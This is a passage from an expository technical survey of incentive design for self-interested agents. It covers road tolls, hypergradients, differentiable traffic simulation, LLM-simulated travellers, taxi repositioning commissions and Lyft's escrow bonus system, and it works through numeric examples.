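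The language-model planner ended up within 10% to 35% of the Saez solution, which the researchers found by starting from the planner's own taxes and improving them. *TaxAgent* (2025), another language-model planner, reportedly raised equality in its simulation without much loss of productivity. Neither result shows that a language model searches better than the older methods.

### Choosing the simulated agents

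Every method in this section finds the best incentive for the simulated agents. That incentive helps real people only if they respond in a similar way to the agents. Mguni and colleagues assume that people come close to a Nash equilibrium and that the designer knows what they want, such as a short commute. In most applications, the designer has to use data to estimate at least part of what people want, which is called calibration.

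In *CALM*, Cheng (2026) uses a standard calibration to fit simulated travellers' choices to survey data. The travellers choose among seven ways to travel, including the subway, a car and walking. The probability of each is exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the options, where U combines time, cost, comfort and habit with a constant for each option. Cheng set the constants using 78,487 trips by 2,382 people in a New York survey, and tested the model on 32,204 trips by 986 other people. Calibration reduced the error, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for a perfect match and 0.69 for no overlap), from 0.156 to 0.004.

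This is a good match, but the constants can make up for almost anything the model leaves out, and a designer needs to know how people respond when prices change. Simulated travellers who mostly kept to their usual way of travelling already had an error of only 0.011. When Cheng raised the subway fare, the subway's share fell from 18.8% to 17.4%, as expected, but Cheng did not compare the size of the fall with the effect of a real fare rise.

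The size matters because, as on the bridge, two models can match today's traffic exactly and still lead to very different tolls if they differ in how many cars each extra unit of toll deters. A designer can tell the models apart only with data in which the toll has varied, and so should look for past price changes or run a small trial before trusting the search.

Researchers now also use language models as simulated travellers, because surveys are slow and often cover narrow groups. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, gave language models different jobs, purposes and attitudes to risk, and had them choose between routes with uncertain travel times. The choices showed known human biases, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. However, some of this behaviour came from the instructions, which told the model how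 attitudes to risk should affect its choices, for example that cautious travellers should prefer predictable routes.

Language models can also make a calibrated simulator worse. Cheng let GPT-4o mini, a small model, plan the travellers' days. The travellers switched modes of transport less often, and their trip times matched the survey slightly better, but the error in the modes' shares rose from 0.001 to between 0.036 and 0.045.

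*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. One model represents a whole group of similar travellers, which avoids a separate call for each person. Each simulated day, the model receives data on how the routes performed and names the routes the group should use more. A fixed rule with step size η then updates the shares. Routes that the model did not name keep a fraction 1 − η of their share, and the named routes divide the rest in proportion to their current shares. Suppose three routes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the model names the second, and η is 1/4. The new shares are 37.5%, 47.5% and 15%.

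The step size shrinks roughly as one over the number of days. On three test networks, traffic came close to the selfish equilibrium within about ten days. When the language model set the shares itself, traffic kept swinging in all but one case. Shrinking steps would make any traveller settle down, so some of the stability under this rule is built in. It is more informative that travellers settled near the equilibrium, because the rule alone does not guarantee that.

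Sun and Li then used the method to test tolls. Travellers could use a free road that takes 45 minutes when empty, or pay 30 Hong Kong dollars for one that takes 30 minutes. About 69% paid. They then added a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first. Hardly anyone used it, but the share on the first toll road rose to 74%. In a version with a faster free road, the share rose from 55% to 66%. An ordinary model that converts time into money predicted no change in either case.

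Real shoppers show a similar decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes the one next to it look better. But Sun and Li had no data on real drivers facing these roads. They also told the language model to reason like a person with limited rationality, and the shares are averages of the six out of ten runs closest to the mean. They recommend treating a disagreement between the two models as a reason to collect data on that choice, not as evidence that the language model is right.

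## Following gradients through the agents' response

A simulator trial gives the designer one score for one incentive. That is enough for Bayesian optimisation when there are only a few numbers to set, but a city that wants a different toll on every busy road at every time of day may have thousands. If the city can also calculate how a small change in each toll would change the score, it can improve all the tolls in a single step. This requires formulas for the agents' rewards or a differentiable simulator.

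The gradient of the designer's objective with respect to an incentive has to include the change in the agents' response, because a toll shortens trips only by moving drivers to other roads. Researchers call this gradient the hypergradient.

### Calculating the slope

Let f(w, x) be a cost that the designer wants to minimise, where w is the incentive and x is the agents' behaviour. If x\*(w) is the equilibrium under w, the chain rule gives

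hypergradient = ∂f/∂w + (dx\*/dw)ᵀ · ∂f/∂x.

The first term is the incentive's direct effect on the cost, such as money paid out. The second is its indirect effect, through changes in the agents' behaviour.

On Pigou's roads, a toll of p on the narrow road leaves a share x = 1 − p of drivers using it, so total travel time is (1 − p)² + p. Each extra unit of toll removes one unit of traffic from the narrow road, and each extra unit of traffic there changes total time by 2x − 1. The hypergradient, which is the slope of total time with respect to the toll, is therefore −(2x − 1) = 2p − 1. A designer who starts with no toll and repeatedly subtracts 0.25 times this slope sets tolls of 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, approaching 0.5.

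The change in equilibrium, dx\*/dw, is harder to find when agents react to one another. If v(x, w) = 0 stands for the conditions that hold at equilibrium, then

dx\*/dw = −[∂v/∂x]⁻¹ · ∂v/∂w.

When the two households pay charges p₁ and p₂ on evening power, they are in equilibrium if 2x₁ + x₂ + p₁ = 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ + p₂ = 0. Inverting the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows that raising p₁ by 0.3 lowers the first household's use by 0.2 and raises the second's by 0.1, because power is less costly for the second when the first uses less. A designer who ignored the second household's reaction would predict a fall of 0.15 for the first and no change for the second.

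The matrix has a row and a column for every choice that every agent makes. With 1,000 households that each choose their electricity use for each of 24 hours, it has 576 million entries. The designer also has to find the equilibrium before calculating the slope, and must find it again after every change in the incentive.

Unrolling avoids inverting the matrix by treating the agents' learning as a chain of calculations and differentiating every step. Suppose drivers move halfway to their new equilibrium each day. A unit of toll has then removed 0.5 units of traffic after one day, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The total gets close to the full effect of 1 only after many steps, and the computer has to store or recompute them all.

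Stopping the unrolling early saves time but can lead to the wrong incentive. If the city also counts each unit of toll as a cost of 0.1, perhaps because of complaints, the best toll on Pigou's road is 0.45. A designer that unrolls only one day settles on 0.4, because it underestimates by half how many drivers the toll moves.

### Tolls that nobody pays

Suppose the search on Pigou's roads starts at a toll of 1.2. The narrow road then costs at least 1.2 and the wide road costs 1, so nobody uses the narrow road. A slightly lower toll would not bring anyone back, so the slope is zero and the search stops. Every trip takes an hour, the same as with no toll. A search that starts at a toll of zero can get stuck at 1.2 too. The slope at zero is −1, so a designer who raises the toll by 1.2 times the size of the slope goes straight to 1.2.

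Maheshwari and colleagues give a similar counterexample with two identical roads whose travel times equal their shares of traffic. If the tolls differ by d, total travel time is (1 + d²)/2 when d is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, everyone takes the cheaper road and total travel time is 1. The slope is zero when the tolls are equal, which is optimal, but also whenever they differ by more than 1. A method that follows the gradient can therefore stop anywhere in two whole regions of bad toll pairs, as well as on the line of optimal ones.

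The externality update escapes because it uses the effect of traffic on delay rather than the effect of the toll on traffic. An empty road has no externality, so its toll falls. With a step size of 0.2, the toll on Pigou's road falls from 1.2 to 0.96, 0.776 and 0.666, and continues towards 0.5.

A designer who follows the slope should start with low tolls and set an upper limit at which some drivers still pay. Assuming that drivers choose partly at random also helps, because it makes the flat region smaller, though it does not remove it. Suppose the share on the narrow road is 1/(1 + exp(c/0.1)), where c is how much more the narrow road costs than the wide one. The best toll is still 0.5, and the slope at a toll of 1.2 is now 0.33, so the search moves back. But at a toll of 2 the slope is below 0.0005, so the search hardly moves.

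The slope can also be too steep. In the taxi example, the driver switches to the suburb when the bonus passes 10, and the platform then earns 15 minus the bonus. With the same amount of randomness, the slope of the platform's score is 12 at a bonus of 10. With a hundredth of the randomness, the slope is about 1,250 at that point and almost zero at a bonus of 9.9. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test where the exact hypergradient reached about 1,000. A search using the exact hypergradient did worse than one using an estimate, and limiting the hypergradient's size did not close the gap.

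### Moving the designer and the agents together

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, avoid solving for the equilibrium at every step. In each round the agents take one learning step, and then the designer adjusts the incentive once. The designer calculates the slope with the matrix formula, using the agents' current behaviour in place of the equilibrium. The slope is wrong at first and becomes accurate as the agents catch up with the incentive.

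Liu and colleagues prove that this reaches the best incentive from any starting point under three main conditions:

- **A stable equilibrium.** Each incentive leads to exactly one equilibrium, and the agents' self-interested adjustments lead towards it from anywhere.
- **A bowl-shaped objective.** The designer's cost is strongly convex in the incentive once the agents' response is included, which means that it curves upwards in every direction.
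- **Slower steps for the designer.** In round k, the designer's step is proportional to 1/(k + 1) and the agents' step to 1/(k + 1)^(2/3).

Pigou's roads meet the second condition if the city considers only tolls between 0 and 1, but not if it allows higher ones. Maheshwari and colleagues' two roads fail it even for small tolls, because adding the same amount to both tolls does not change the traffic. Without this condition, the method may find only a local optimum.

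The squared error in the incentive shrinks as k^(−2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. When agents divide themselves among a fixed set of options, such as routes, the proven rate is k^(−2/7), and halving the error takes about 11 times as many rounds. This version uses different step sizes and moves a small, shrinking share of agents onto every option so that no route empties too early.

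Liu and colleagues tested the method on setting emission taxes for 100 firms, comparing it with two methods that solve for the equilibrium every time.

| Method | Rounds | Time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for the equilibrium, then unroll | 519 | 137.89 ms | 71.56 s |
| Solve for the equilibrium, then invert the matrix | 626 | 18.04 ms | 11.29 s |
| One step each | 813 | 2.57 ms | 2.09 s |

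The new method needed more rounds, but each took much less computation. In a second test, the city could toll only 20 roads in the Sioux Falls network, and drivers chose routes partly at random. The method failed after a few rounds when the researchers didn't keep a small share of drivers on every route. The step sizes from the proof gave the fastest and steadiest progress of the four settings they tried.

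The designer still has to invert a matrix in every round and know the formulas for the agents' rewards. Knowing these formulas may be realistic for road delays, but is less so for what each household is willing to give up.

### Differentiating through a learning step

When agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error, there may be no formula for their equilibrium. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that instead differentiates through the agents' learning rule, which gives a slope called a meta-gradient. The agents act under the current incentive and update their strategies once. They then act again with the new strategies, and the designer measures its own score. Since each update depends on the rewards the agents received, the designer can calculate how a different incentive would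 have changed the update and therefore the score.

A planner that is itself an ordinary reinforcement learner, like the one in *The AI Economist*, has trouble judging a bonus because agents change their behavior only after they have learned from it. The score when the bonus is paid therefore doesn't show whether it was a good idea.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of those agents loses 1. The designer can give each agent a bonus of up to 2. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best result is for three agents to leave, earning 30 in total, while the other two lose 1 each and receive bonuses of just over 1 each. Subtracting the losses and bonuses leaves a total of about 26. The meta-gradient method reached about 26, and with ten agents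 and five needed at the lever it reached about 40, also the best possible result. With an ordinary reinforcement learner as the designer, only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the researchers' tuning.

The gradient through a learning step, or meta-gradient, is also useful where the gradient at equilibrium is zero. In Escape Room, a bonus of 0.5 for pulling the lever does not change the equilibrium, because the penalty for pulling it is still larger. But the bonus makes agents abandon the lever more slowly, and the meta-gradient includes this effect as long as they still sometimes pull it.

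The researchers also set taxes in a small version of the simulated economy from *The AI Economist*, scoring them by productivity times equality. Their taxes scored higher than the US federal schedule and an ordinary reinforcement learner. Equality was lower than under the federal schedule, but the less skilled agents earned more because they sold more to the skilled ones. Each method had only four runs. The researchers rebuilt the reinforcement learner from its published description, and it did not beat the federal schedule, although it had in the original study. Some of the difference may therefore come from how they rebuilt or tuned it.

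Looking only one update ahead can make the designer short-sighted. In one run where the agents had first learned without taxes, the designer quickly raised taxes on skilled agents until incomes were almost equal, and the score peaked around episode 1,300. The agents then worked less, and activity reached its lowest point around episode 8,900 before recovering. In a simulator, the slump only uses up computing time, but real taxpayers would have to live through it.

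To differentiate through the agents' learning, the designer needs access to each agent's strategy parameters and updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead fit models to the agents' behaviour, but they did not do so in these experiments.

### Turning the equilibrium into a constraint

Wei and colleagues avoid both the matrix and the chain of learning steps. Their designer chooses the payments and the agents' strategies together, subject to the constraint

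Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ; wᵢ) − Σᵢ Vᵢ\*(wᵢ) ≥ 0.

Here Vᵢ(πᵢ; wᵢ) is agent i's expected return from strategy πᵢ under payments wᵢ, and Vᵢ\*(wᵢ) is the highest expected return it could get under those payments. Since Vᵢ can't exceed Vᵢ\*, the constraint holds only if every agent is doing as well as it can. At each step, the algorithm adjusts payments and strategies both to improve the designer's score and to reduce any violation of the constraint.

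This first-order method uses only the slopes of these functions, not their second derivatives. Some of the slopes are simple. The slope of an agent's return with respect to a payment for some action is how often the agent takes that action, with later times counting for less. The constraint's slope is therefore the difference between this frequency under the current strategy and under the best strategy.

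The method assumes that no agent affects another. If agents interact, maximising the sum of their returns gives the social optimum rather than the equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, the sum is highest when half the drivers take each road, so the constraint would wrongly imply that drivers split evenly without a toll.

*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) extends first-order methods to bidders who affect one another, by solving an additional game for each slope. Although this avoids the matrix inverse, each step in that game needs a number of evaluations that grows with the square of the number of bidders, so 100 bidders need on the order of 10,000.

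Wei and colleagues prove only that the method approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the result, and this may be far from the best solution. In their example, one agent changes its behaviour for a payment of 1 and another for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if either changes and 6 if both do. It does best by paying only the first agent, for a net gain of 4. But paying nobody is also a stationary point, because a very small payment costs money and changes nothing.

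Their experiment with two simulated robots on a grid shows how much the starting point matters. The designer wanted each robot to go to a goal it liked less than its favourite. All three runs started with payments of 2 to each robot, but with different strategies.

| Starting strategies | Final payments | Designer's final score |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
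| The strategies that the designer would like best | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| A mixture, with only the first robot likely to cooperate | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The method gave its worst result when it started from how the robots would really behave, which is probably where most designers would start. A designer should run the method from several starting points, including the behaviour they hope for, and keep the best result.

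### Leaving out the agents' response

In some problems, the designer can find the right incentive without knowing how the equilibrium changes. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, propose the rule

p(k+1) = p(k) + β · ∇Φ(x(k)),

where Φ is the social cost and ∇Φ lists how fast it rises with each agent's action. An agent's charge goes up if more of its action would harm the system, and down if more would help. They call this the social gradient.

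Suppose the utility wants each household to use one unit less than usual, and Φ is half the sum of the squared distances from this target. With charges of 3 and 0, the first household uses 2 units less than usual and the second 1 unit more. The rule lowers the first charge and raises the second in the ratio 1 to 2. A step against the hypergradient does the same, but in the ratio 4 to 5. Both directions reduce the social cost.

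This works because higher charges reduce use overall. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that each agent's own action affects its marginal cost more than the other agents' actions do. Under this assumption, if the designer changes the charges in any combination, the sum over all agents of the change in charge times the change in use is negative. A small enough step along the social gradient therefore always lowers the social cost, even though the designer does not know the agents' private costs.

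When agents are at equilibrium inside their ranges, each agent's marginal private cost equals minus its charge, so the externality minus the current charge is exactly ∇Φ and the rule is the same as the externality update. Unlike the externality update, the social gradient does not need private costs while the agents are still adjusting. Its proof also covers cases where one household affects another more than the reverse, unlike the global guarantee for the externality update in these games.

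Like the proof for the externality update, this proof covers any learning rule that reliably leads to the equilibrium, provided that the incentives change slowly enough. It also requires the social optimum to lie strictly inside the agents' ranges, and the designer to know a safe set of incentives that contains the right one. The designer skips any update that would leave this set. On Pigou's roads, the safe set might be tolls from 0.1 to 0.9, so the proof would not cover a toll that starts at 1.2. The designer's rule would still lower the toll from 1.2, because ∇Φ is −1 when the narrow road is empty.

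The researchers tested the rule on a game with five agents and another with two. In the five-agent game, the charges converged to the right values from all 100 random starting points, whether the agents moved towards the equilibrium or towards their best replies. In the two-agent game, they varied how much more slowly the charges moved than the agents. Charges that moved too fast responded to behaviour that had not settled, while those that moved too slowly took longer to become accurate.

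The rule requires a separate charge for each agent's action. A utility that sets one price for all its customers, or a city that can toll only 20 roads, cannot use it directly and has to work out how agents respond to the prices or tolls it can set. The designer also has to know Φ, which is easier for a target such as the load on a transformer than for a welfare target that includes households' private costs.

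### A differentiable model of Chicago

Seo (2026), in *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice*, built a traffic simulator that also calculates how its results change with its inputs. It uses automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary steps and applies the chain rule to each. Working backwards from total travel time, it finds the slope with respect to every toll at once, usually in two to five times the time one simulation takes. On two small networks, the slopes generally agreed with estimates made by changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the simulation.

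Seo then set tolls on a model of the Chicago road network with 2,557 links and about 1.17 million vehicles. Tolls could differ across 383 congested links and 40 time periods, giving 15,320 tolls in total. One simulation took 0.2 seconds, and finding all the slopes took another 0.6 seconds. Finding them by changing each toll separately and rerunning the simulation would have taken about 51 minutes per step.

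After 10,000 steps, which took 8,373 seconds on one graphics processor, total travel time had fallen by 54.5%, from 1,120,100 to 509,743 vehicle-hours. The average trip went from about 58 minutes to 26. Most of the gain came in the first 3,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of computing. The average toll was equivalent to about 5 minutes of travel time, or $2, and most of the tolls were in and around the congested centre.

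With the same computing time, a method that estimates the slope by changing all the tolls at random cut travel time by only 32%. It set similar tolls on all the roads because it could not reliably isolate each toll's effect. Seo did not compare the results with marginal-cost tolls, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler rule would have achieved.

The 54.5% figure depends on how the model assumes drivers respond. At each junction, drivers compare the current cost, in time and tolls, of reaching their destination by each possible next road. The share that takes a road is proportional to exp(−cost/10), so nearly everyone takes the lowest-cost one. Drivers update their routes every five minutes from current conditions. They do not learn from earlier days or predict how traffic will change, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium. The same vehicles leave at the same times whatever the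 tolls are, so drivers cannot respond by taking a train or staying at home.

The search needs the small amount of randomness in the model. If every driver always took the cheapest route, a tiny change in a toll would almost never change anyone's choice, so the slope for that toll would be zero. Even with randomness, Seo found that the simulator often produced zero slopes, which can stall the search. The objective also included a small penalty on the square of each toll, so the search lowers tolls on roads that nobody uses. On Pigou's roads, this penalty would slowly reduce a toll of 1.2 until drivers returned.

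Congestion without tolls was severe in the simulation, partly because all the vehicles set off within one hour and Seo raised demand by half for the middle 20 minutes. The tolls could therefore save more time than they would in a milder rush hour. A city considering such tolls should simulate them again with more randomness in route choice and with drivers who can change their departure times, and check how much of the saving remains.

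## Moving taxi drivers to where passengers are

Mguni and colleagues searched for incentives that spread a crowd out, but tested their method only with invented rewards. Shou and Di (2020), in *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of two-loop search to draw taxi drivers away from the zones with the best fares, first in toy examples and then with New York taxi records.

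### Two drivers and two passengers

In the toy example, two drivers are each one step away from the same two zones. A $7 fare is about to appear in one zone and a $3 fare in the other. If both drivers go to the same zone, each has an even chance of getting the fare. The table gives one driver's expected earnings.

| | Other driver goes for $7 | Other driver goes for $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go for $7 | 3.50 | 7.00 |
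| Go for $3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Each driver expects to earn more by going for the $7 fare, whatever the other does, so both go there and the $3 passenger gets no taxi. Suppose the platform deducts $1.10 from the $7 fare. If both drivers still go for it, each expects $5.90/2 = $2.95, less than the $3 available in the other zone. One of them moves, and both passengers get a taxi. Any deduction between $1 and $5.50 has this effect. Above $5.50, both drivers go for the $3 passenger, because an even chance of $3 is worth more than what remains of the $7 fare.

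The deduction makes it worthwhile for one driver to move, but doesn't determine which one. Shou and Di's drivers start in different zones, so a shared strategy can send them different ways. Two drivers in identical positions who choose at random often go for the same passenger. With a deduction of $1.10, they are in equilibrium when each goes for the larger fare with probability 98.9%, so both passengers get a taxi only about 2% of the time. Even with a deduction of $4, which makes the two fares equal, both passengers get a taxi only half the time.

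A platform can avoid this problem by offering only one driver a bonus of just over $0.50 for going to the $3 passenger. That driver then earns slightly more than the $3.50 from competing for the larger fare, and the other driver still prefers the $7 passenger. Sadeghi and Smith (2019) calculate such payments for a whole fleet in *On Re-Balancing Self-Interested Agents in Ride-Sourcing Transportation Networks*. Each driver receives the difference between what she expects to earn at her best alternative and what she expects where the company wants her to wait, including the cost of driving there.

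They also propose showing only some drivers where the others are, which requires no payments. In their example with two drivers and two waiting places, the drivers end up in the same place if both or neither can see the other's position, but in different places if only one can. On real ride data, the two methods improved expected response times by 20% to 80%. Both methods require the company to know how much profit each driver expects from each location.

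### A commission for a hundred drivers

Shou and Di's second example has 100 drivers, 50 requests at $10 in a busy zone and 20 requests at $4.90 in a quiet one. If everyone goes to the busy zone, each driver expects $5, so nobody leaves. The drivers serve 50 of the 70 requests, or 71.4%.

The platform charges a commission that depends on how crowded a zone is. If D is the number of requests divided by the number of drivers, the commission is

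α · (1 − D) when D is at most 1, and zero otherwise.

The designer chooses α, the commission rate in a zone with drivers but no requests. One number then sets the commission in every zone, so the search has only one dimension. The platform's score is

0.6 · (share of requests served) + 0.4 · (1 − commission as a share of fares).

The second term is there because drivers may leave a platform that takes too much.

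To serve every request, the platform has to get 20 drivers into the quiet zone, where each earns $4.90. The other 80 share 50 requests, so D is 0.625 and the commission is 0.375α. Each of them expects to earn 10 · 0.625 · (1 − 0.375α), or 6.25 · (1 − 0.375α). Setting this equal to 4.90 gives α = 0.576, which Shou and Di round up to 0.58. With a higher α, the platform would collect more commission without serving more requests.

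| α | Drivers in the quiet zone | Requests served | Commission as a share of fares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.4% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 72.9% | 3% | 0.83 |
| 0.58 | 20 | 100% | 18% | 0.93 |

Passengers pay $98 more in total because 20 more of them get a ride. Drivers earn about $4.90 each instead of $5, so the platform collects about $108. The best α also depends on the weights in the score. If the weight on the share of requests served were below about 0.39 instead of 0.6, the platform would do better to charge no commission.

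Shou and Di then used Bayesian optimisation to search for α, with simulated drivers learning from scratch for each value tried. The search chose 0.55, which scored 0.90. They attribute the difference from the derived answer to the drivers' random choices. In the derivation, exactly 20 drivers go to the quiet zone, but the simulated drivers share one strategy, under which each goes there with a certain probability. If that probability is 20%, exactly 20 drivers go only about 10% of the time, and on average 1.6 of the 20 requests there get no driver.

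Random choices also make the quiet zone less attractive, because a driver who goes there may find too many others. At a probability of 20%, the expected earnings there are $4.51 instead of $4.90. Recalculating the equilibrium with this risk included gives a best α of about 0.54, with 17% of drivers in the quiet zone, 95% of requests served and a score of 0.90. The search therefore found almost exactly the best α for drivers who choose at random. The score changes by less than 0.001 between α = 0.53 and α = 0.59, so the precise value hardly matters.

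### How the simulated drivers learn

The inner loop uses mean-field actor-critic, a method with two neural networks. The actor chooses the driver's action, and the critic estimates how much the driver will earn from it.

A driver knows only the time and the zone she is in. She can stay or move to one of four neighbouring zones, and the actor gives a probability for each of these five options. Her earnings also depend on where the other drivers go, but using every driver's choice as an input to the critic would be impractical, because 12,000 drivers with five options each have 5^12,000 possible combinations. The mean-field approximation replaces all those choices with one number, for which Shou and Di use the ratio of requests to drivers in the zone the driver is entering, the same D as in the commission.

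In the two-driver example without a deduction, the critic learns that entering the $7 zone is worth 3.50 when D is 0.5 and 7 when D is 1. After each move, training shifts the critic's estimate towards

the fare just earned + the highest value the critic expects from the next position.

Future fares count in full because drivers do not discount money they will earn later the same day.

The actor learns from the advantage of each move, which is its expected value minus the average value of all the driver's possible moves. Suppose each of the two drivers goes to either zone with probability 1/2. The $7 zone is worth (3.50 + 7)/2 = $5.25 on average, and the $3 zone is worth (1.50 + 3)/2 = $2.25. The average of the two is $3.75, so the advantages are +$1.50 and −$1.50, and training makes both drivers more likely to choose the $7 zone.

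All drivers of the same type share one actor and one critic, so each learns from the others' experience. The critic uses D only during training. After that, drivers need only the actor, which takes their own zone and the time as input.

Training sometimes settles on slightly different strategies for the same α, so the scores are noisy. Shou and Di also note that their drivers' game may not be a potential game, so the convergence guarantees that Mguni and colleagues rely on may not apply. Instead, they checked that drivers' earnings and the share of requests served had levelled off.

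### A toll on New York's taxis

Five years before New York began charging a congestion toll, Shou and Di used the same method to look for the best toll on taxis entering the centre of Manhattan, between 19th and 59th Streets. They used taxi records from 4 to 8 p.m. on weekdays in May 2014, with about 100,000 trips an evening, and divided the city into 337 squares with 1 km sides.

The model has 12,000 yellow taxis and 5,000 green ones. Green taxis may not pick up passengers in most of Manhattan or at the two airports, so each type has its own actor and critic. The driver pays the toll to enter the centre if the taxi is empty, and the passenger pays it otherwise. Demand falls by 0.22% for each 1% rise in the fare.

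The planner wants few taxis in the centre but does not want to overload the subway with passengers who cannot find one. Its score is

−(w · T + (1 − w) · S),

where T is the share of all taxis that are in the centre and S is the extra crowding in the 20 busiest squares of the subway. Shou and Di set w to 0.2, and the search found a best toll of $5.10.

| | No toll | $5.10 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Share of taxis in the centre | 32% | 26% |
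| Extra subway crowding | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average driver's return | 79.3 | 75.2 |
| Planner's score | −0.092 | −0.085 |

The score improved by 7.9%, while the average driver's return fell by about 5%. Taxis moved away from the centre, and more waited near the airports.

The best toll depends heavily on w. With w = 0, the planner cares only about the subway and charges nothing. The best toll is $4.20 at w = 0.1 and $5.10 at w = 0.2. Above w = 0.5 it is about $10, the highest toll the researchers allowed, so the true best toll may be higher. In the table, the $5.10 toll takes 6 points off T and adds 0.6 points to S, so it beats no toll only if w is above 1/11. A planner who is unsure whether w is 0.05 or 0.2 therefore can't yet decide whether to charge a toll.

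The model takes trip times from past records, so removing taxis from the centre does not speed up the remaining traffic. The model also assumes that everyone who fails to get a taxi takes the subway, and that all drivers of one type behave alike and choose perfectly. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works on a problem of this size than that $5.10 was the right toll.

The search was also slow, because training the drivers for one toll took about 38 hours on one graphics processor. It started with five tolls and settled by about the seventh toll it chose after that. Those twelve runs would take 19 days one after another. Changing w affects the planner's score but not the drivers' rewards, so tolls already tried don't need new training if a designer has saved T and S for every trial. A designer should therefore save both, not just the score.

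### Hiring some of the drivers

*Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of the retraining. The platform hires some drivers and trains them to follow its goals, while the rest keep seeking fares. In training, the hired drivers' reward is a fixed amount per trip, whatever the fare, reduced according to Shou and Di's commission formula. The platform has to choose how many drivers to hire and what value of α to use.

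Park and colleagues train a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another one. It takes the number of hired drivers and α as inputs and produces the drivers' strategies, so a single training run covers every combination of the two, instead of each needing its own. To check the result, the researchers retrained one driver at a time while the others kept their strategies. The retrained driver gained almost nothing, so the strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium.

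The platform's score combines requests served with profit after hiring costs. On New York taxi data with 100 drivers, the best choices raised this score by 0.7% to 13.9%, depending on the hourly cost of hiring and other settings. At $4 an hour, the best choice was to hire 55 drivers, which raised the score by 7.3%.

Fleet size mattered more. With 100 drivers, increasing the share of hired drivers raised the number of passengers served by 16.4% and fares by 1.5%. With 60 drivers, it raised passengers served by 5.3% but lowered fares by 3.2%, because there was already enough work for everyone and the hired drivers did not look for the best-paid trips. With 200 drivers, it made no noticeable difference, since even selfish drivers covered most of the demand. A platform should therefore check that its problem is the distribution of its drivers, rather than their number, before paying to move them.

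### Lyft's escrow accounts

Ride-hailing companies also pay drivers to go where drivers are scarce. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) describes how Lyft changed the way it does this. Lyft charges riders more when demand is high, and used to give the driver a share of this surcharge. Drivers saw the current surcharges on a coloured map. But the surcharge in a zone had often vanished by the time a driver got there, and experienced drivers advised others not to chase it. Since the bonus was a percentage of the fare, drivers also had a reason to refuse short trips.

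Lyft replaced this with a fixed bonus, called a Personal Power Zone. A driver who enters the zone on her map qualifies for the amount shown and receives it after her next ride.

The first version paid bonuses based on the value of one more driver in each zone. This value falls sharply once there are enough drivers. If a zone has ten waiting passengers and nine drivers, a tenth driver is worth a whole fare and an eleventh is worth almost nothing. The system sent many drivers at once based on the value of the first one. It sometimes spent up to 15 times its budget, and Lyft had to withdraw the product from a major city.

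The surcharges that fund the bonuses are also not final until a ride ends, whereas the bonus has to attract the driver before the ride begins. Ong and colleagues solved this with an escrow mechanism, a set of virtual accounts, one for each location:

1. When the platform assigns a driver to a rider, it credits the rider's expected surcharge to the account for the pick-up location. It corrects the amount if the rider cancels or the trip changes.
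2. An optimiser decides what share of the idle drivers in each zone to invite to each nearby zone, allowing for the probability that they will go.
3. A second optimiser sets the bonuses. Everyone invited to the same zone gets the same offer, which is roughly the balance in the accounts around that zone divided by the number of drivers it expects to come.

Suppose riders leaving a concert have paid $60 in surcharges, and the system invites 20 drivers but expects only 12 to come, so it offers $5 each. If all 20 come, the bonuses cost $100, and the $40 shortfall reduces what the system can offer there until new surcharges cover it. Bonuses can therefore exceed the budget only briefly. The optimiser tries to maximise total fares excluding surcharges, because including them could reward the shortages that raise prices.

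Measuring the effect was difficult because drivers with and without the new bonus compete for the same riders. In a trial of a similar incentive, a simple comparison of drivers with and without it suggested that bookings rose by 39.7%, but most of that increase was rides taken from drivers in the other group. Comparing whole days with and without the incentive gave an increase of 1.6%, and a model that corrected for the competition gave 1.2%. Using this model, Ong and colleagues found that the new bonuses raised bookings by just over 0.5%, or tens of millions of dollars a year. Pick-up times fell by 1.1%, and drivers cancelled 12.5% fewer rides. Total driver earnings did not change, but median hourly earnings rose by $0.20. Lyft now uses the system in all 320 of its cities.

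These effects were measured on a live platform, but against the old surcharge system, not against having no incentive. Simulations for four cities had predicted average gains of 0.5% to 3.6%. Ong and colleagues had expected these estimates to be too high, because each simulation covered only one period and ignored drivers that earlier bonuses had moved.

### What a bonus map is worth

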